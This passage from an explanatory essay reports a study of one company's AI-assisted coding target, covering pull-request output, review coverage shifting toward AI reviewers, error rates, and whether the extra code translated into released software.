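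The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Not all of this increase was due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. By comparing developers with their own earlier work and with other developers at the company in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

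Announcing a target in advance gives people a reason to cheat, for instance by splitting one change into three pull requests. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests.

The reviewers had a harder time. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

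| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

This company kept up by checking less, unlike the manager in the claims office, who checked everything and fell behind. Its AI-written code was merged as often as its other code, but that is hard to interpret because a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer and reviewers approved many of the others without comment.

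Mistakes didn't suddenly increase. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. If that continues, the company may have found a cheap conversion in Christiano's sense, with AI systems doing most of the reviewing. But these measures would miss faults nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to change in a few years. He and his colleagues say their checks don't show what the additional code was worth.

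The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It set no limit on how much developers could spend on AI, and by April 2026 they were spending $856 each per month on Claude Code. The estimated gain was 44% in its newer programs but only 12% in its older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. A firm that mostly maintains old software should therefore expect a smaller gain.

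### From more code to more use

A pull request is only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30% (as reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

There are several possible reasons for this. Deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what went wrong may have held up the releases, rather than writing the code. The additional software may have been less useful than what already existed. Or people may already have had enough software, in which case even excellent programs would have found few new users, whether machines or humans had written them.

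If a program triples the number of leaflets that Ana's hospital translates but patients read no more of them, the program may still translate as well as Ana. To find out whether it can replace her, the hospital would have to ask whether patients would have read more if she had translated the extra leaflets.
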